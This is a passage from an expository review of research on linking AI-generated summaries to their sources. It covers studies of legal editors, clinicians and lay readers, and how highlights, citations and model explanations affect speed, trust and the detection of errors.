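None of the three systems explains its own selection. A program that lists S1, S2 and S4 shows that the planning model left out S3, but not why. The planning model is an ordinary language model, so its choice raises the same questions as a summary written in one go. But the choice is easier to study as a list, because an experimenter can move S3 to the front of the source and count how often it appears in 20 plans, without having to judge whether 20 differently worded summaries mention the unions.

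A visible plan also explains only the summary that the system wrote from it. Wan and colleagues tried to extend GenerationPrograms to finished texts by giving the system an existing answer and asking for a program that would recreate it. Its programs matched the source sentences that people had marked much better than a direct request for citations did, scoring 47.4 compared with 7.8. Wan and colleagues describe the result as contributive attribution, but the system had not written the answers, so its programs could only propose a way of producing them. For an answer about the Ohio River, the program produced a similar text but added that the river was the largest tributary of the Mississippi. Even a program that reproduced an answer word for word would be only one of many ways to produce it.

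## What readers gain from links between summary and source

Most readers of AI summaries see links to the source, such as a citation after a sentence or a passage that lights up when they point at a phrase, but never a plan or an attribution graph. A link can help a reader find errors, work faster, or understand how the system produced the summary, and it may do one of these without the others. For example, a reader who sees "six weeks" highlighted in S2 might save time by quickly accepting the duration in sentence A, but miss an error because they didn't notice the word "expects".

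### Two legal editors and two kinds of highlight

An early direct comparison comes from the publisher Thomson Reuters, where editors trained as lawyers summarise the allegations in new court cases. *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes a summariser, trained on 800,000 cases, that writes the first draft. In a blind test, editors judged 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of human-written ones (each with a margin of 10 points). An editor therefore still checked every draft against the case, which could be 10 to 100 pages long.

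The researchers tested two ways of highlighting the case. Attention highlights showed the model's average attention to each word in shades of blue. Overlap highlights marked the sentences whose wording best matched the summary, all in one shade. In the first round, two experienced editors each reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without highlights. Three weeks later, each reviewed 11 new cases with overlap highlights and another 11 without. The table gives the median time per case in seconds.

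| | Round 1: attention highlights | Round 1: none | Round 2: overlap highlights | Round 2: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |
| Both | 82.9 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 119.5 |

The saving with attention highlights was statistically significant, with a median of 37% per case. Overlap highlights made almost no difference.

The results for each editor make the comparison less clear. Without highlights, Editor 1 took 131.7 seconds per case in the first round but only 72.2 in the second, slightly less than with attention highlights. Neither time involved highlights, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps practice or easier cases. Because Norkute and colleagues timed the two kinds of highlight in separate rounds, anything else that changed between rounds could have affected the comparison. The significance test also treats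 the cases as a sample, but all the times came from the same two people, so it is weak evidence about other editors.

Attention highlights covered much of the text in graded shades, while overlap highlights marked a few sentences. Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better partly because they reflected the model's decisions more closely. They also point out that the shading suited how editors normally scan a case. Showing overlap scores in graded shades would help separate these two effects.

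Nobody assessed the quality of the edited summaries, so the editors may have saved time by checking less. Norkute and colleagues think greater trust in the attention highlights was probably one reason the editors worked faster. With overlap highlights, the editors felt they had to check the highlighting as well as the summary, and that extra checking may have been worthwhile.

Attention highlights helped the editors correct some errors. In one case, the summary described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and the highlighted text helped the editor notice and fix it. The editors also found details in lightly shaded passages that they could add to a summary. Overlap highlights were less useful for finding such details because they marked text that the summary already resembled.

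### What the shading seemed to prove

The shading gave the editors the impression that the system "did look at whole case", as one of them put it, and this increased their trust even when the summary was wrong. The highlights do not justify that impression, because attention values existed only for the first 4,800 words of a case and the program set the rest to zero. The pages at the end of a longer case were unshaded because there was no data for them, not because the model had read them and found nothing important.

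Even within the first 4,800 words, light shading is weak evidence, because a word can receive a little attention without affecting the summary.

One editor reported seeing light blue shading but no injuries, and felt confident that the shading would have marked any injuries in the case. But an injury first mentioned after the 4,800-word limit would not have been shaded, so the editor would have had to search the case itself to rule out an omission. The highlights came from inside the model and sped up the work, but they gave this editor a false idea of what the system had read.

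### Links that help readers find errors

Links can help readers find errors even if they do not show how the model wrote the summary. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise medical notes, divide each summary into claims, and match the claims to passages in the notes. Pointing at a claim highlighted the matching passage. GPT-4 made the links after writing the summary, and the researchers acknowledge that the links do not necessarily reflect how it wrote the text. Doctors reviewed 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 12 incorrect, and 18 to have smaller problems.

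Twenty people, many of them from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions about the notes. Some summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, and the questions about these summaries required readers to notice where the summary and the note disagreed. Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with links, compared with 12.5% when they had the same two texts side by side without links. They also took an average of 1.8 minutes with links instead of 2.9. On summaries that doctors had verified, links saved time too, but the rise in correct answers from 75% to 90% was not statistically significant.

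Participants were about equally confident with and without links, although they were usually wrong without them. A reader's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a link has helped.

This is the best evidence here that links help people find errors in summaries, but the test made the task easier. The questions directed readers to the part of the summary that contained an error, which an ordinary reader would have to find unaided. The notes were also short, typically about 300 words, so readers without links could have read the whole note. The benefit might be larger or smaller with a 100-page court case.

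### Highlights that make errors easier to miss

Other experiments, on answers to questions, found that highlights can instead make wrong answers harder to spot. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark the facts in a question and the places where their answers used them. Sixty-three students then judged whether answers to maths and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each. Highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%.

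The net effect depends on how often the model is right. If r is the share of correct answers, highlights improve overall accuracy when

$$84.5r + 54.8(1-r) > 78.8r + 72.2(1-r)$$

This holds when r is above about 0.75. But readers can judge more answers correctly overall and still accept more wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers were correct, readers with highlights would judge about 82 answers correctly instead of 78, but they would accept 4.5 wrong answers on average instead of 2.8. For a doctor or lawyer, those extra errors could matter more than the overall gain.

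The quality of the highlights may matter too. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) reports a user study in which 12 people checked answers with good highlights, poor highlights or none. With good highlights, people took 149 seconds per answer and were 86.4% accurate, compared with 172 seconds and 84.1% without highlights. With poor highlights, they took 163 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 77.3%. With only 12 participants, the gap between good highlights and none could easily be due to chance.

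Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared source passages with a model's written explanations by asking 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had a model's explanation of why the answer was right. The table's fourth row is calculated from the two rows above it, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

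| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI system (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Explanations were the fastest form of help and produced the most trust, but people who had them missed more than half of the errors. They also accepted nearly all the correct answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Measuring only speed and overall accuracy would not have revealed the missed errors.

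Part of the effect probably comes from the prompt, which told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The damage occurred mainly with longer answers that listed or summarised several points. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. Summaries are more like the longer answers, so these results give some reason to prefer source passages to a model's explanation of why its summary is right.

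Readers may be less likely to rely too much on an AI-generated summary when they have the source as well as an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations did not necessarily make people rely too much on a fact-checking system when they could also read the evidence.

### Trust without checking

A citation can increase trust even if nobody follows it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer. A program found the citations by web search after the chatbot answered, so the citations could not have influenced the text. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation worked about as well as five. They hovered over a citation to see its address for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations.

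The paper's abstract says the increase in trust held even for random citations, but the analysis does not establish this. Random citations reduced trust compared with relevant ones. The direct comparison with uncited answers covered only random citations that people had checked, and the average ratings, 7.55 and 7.73 out of 10, did not differ significantly. People who checked citations also gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show whether the added trust was misplaced.

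Whether people check a summary against its sources depends partly on how easy it is to do so. *Show me the evidence* notes that only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked links to outside sources. When its own experiment put the documents inside the task, about two-thirds of participants opened all of them. However, their task was to check facts, and most people don't read summaries for that purpose.

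Trust may also discourage checking among professionals. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reports that surveyed clinicians who use AI to draft medical documents checked an average of 70% of the output. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had seen errors checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on risky passages, but the survey could not distinguish them from those who had become complacent.

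Users' opinions of speed can also be unreliable. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that access to AI summaries did not significantly reduce the time physicians took to answer questions about patients, yet 87.5% of the physicians said the tool would make them faster. They may have been thinking of busier conditions than the test reproduced. Either way, developers have to measure whether links save time.

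### When support is enough

Many readers do not need to know how the model wrote a summary. For example, the analysts for whom B and colleagues designed their system could report the date 1889 and cite S1, even if the model had recalled the date from training.

Links to the source can help readers correct errors in a summary. Kahl and colleagues examined a summary that described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the condition was "moderate". A doctor who finds the original note can correct the word without knowing why the model changed it. For this purpose, the best link is the one that most reliably leads to the right decision, whether or not it reflects how the model produced the summary.

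A linked passage has to be short enough to read but long enough to let the reader check the summary. In the experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, selected passages halved the checking time but supported fewer sentences than whole documents did. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) warns that very fine citations can leave readers to piece together scattered fragments, many of them irrelevant, and treats the best balance for human readers as an open question. Letting readers decide when to stop reading evidence may help. In a user study in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people who received evidence a little at a time could not reach a decision in 5% of cases, compared with 23% for those who received a fixed selection.

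Links from a summary to its source still cannot show readers what the summary omits. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that addresses this problem for lawyers who review sworn testimony. A language model lists the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The prototype also checks citations. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony gives the amount without stating that the policy was for life insurance. The tool marks the citation as insufficient and leaves the correction to the lawyer. Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with users, so it is unclear whether it helps lawyers catch more errors or leads them to overlook facts missing from the list.

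### When the process matters

The Thomson Reuters editor needed only the court case to correct the car accident error, but a developer who wants to prevent similar errors has to know what caused this one. The model may have misread a passage about an accident, or it may have produced a familiar type of case from its training. A link to the correct passage would look the same either way. Removing or changing the passage would help to distinguish the two causes, which might need different remedies.

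An auditor also needs to know more than whether the sources support each sentence. If a company promises that its summaries use only a client's documents, it breaks that promise when the model uses a fact recalled from training, even if the documents contain the same fact. A system could also be biased, consistently favouring whichever article came first, while every summary passed a support check. An auditor would have to change the sources and compare many summaries.

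Anyone who checks only part of a system's output is predicting what the rest is like. A random sample can justify that prediction only for documents similar to those sampled. At Thomson Reuters, accurate summaries of short cases would not have revealed the summariser's 4,800-word limit. An editor who knew about the limit could predict that the summariser might miss allegations that first appeared on page 60, and would know to read the later pages.
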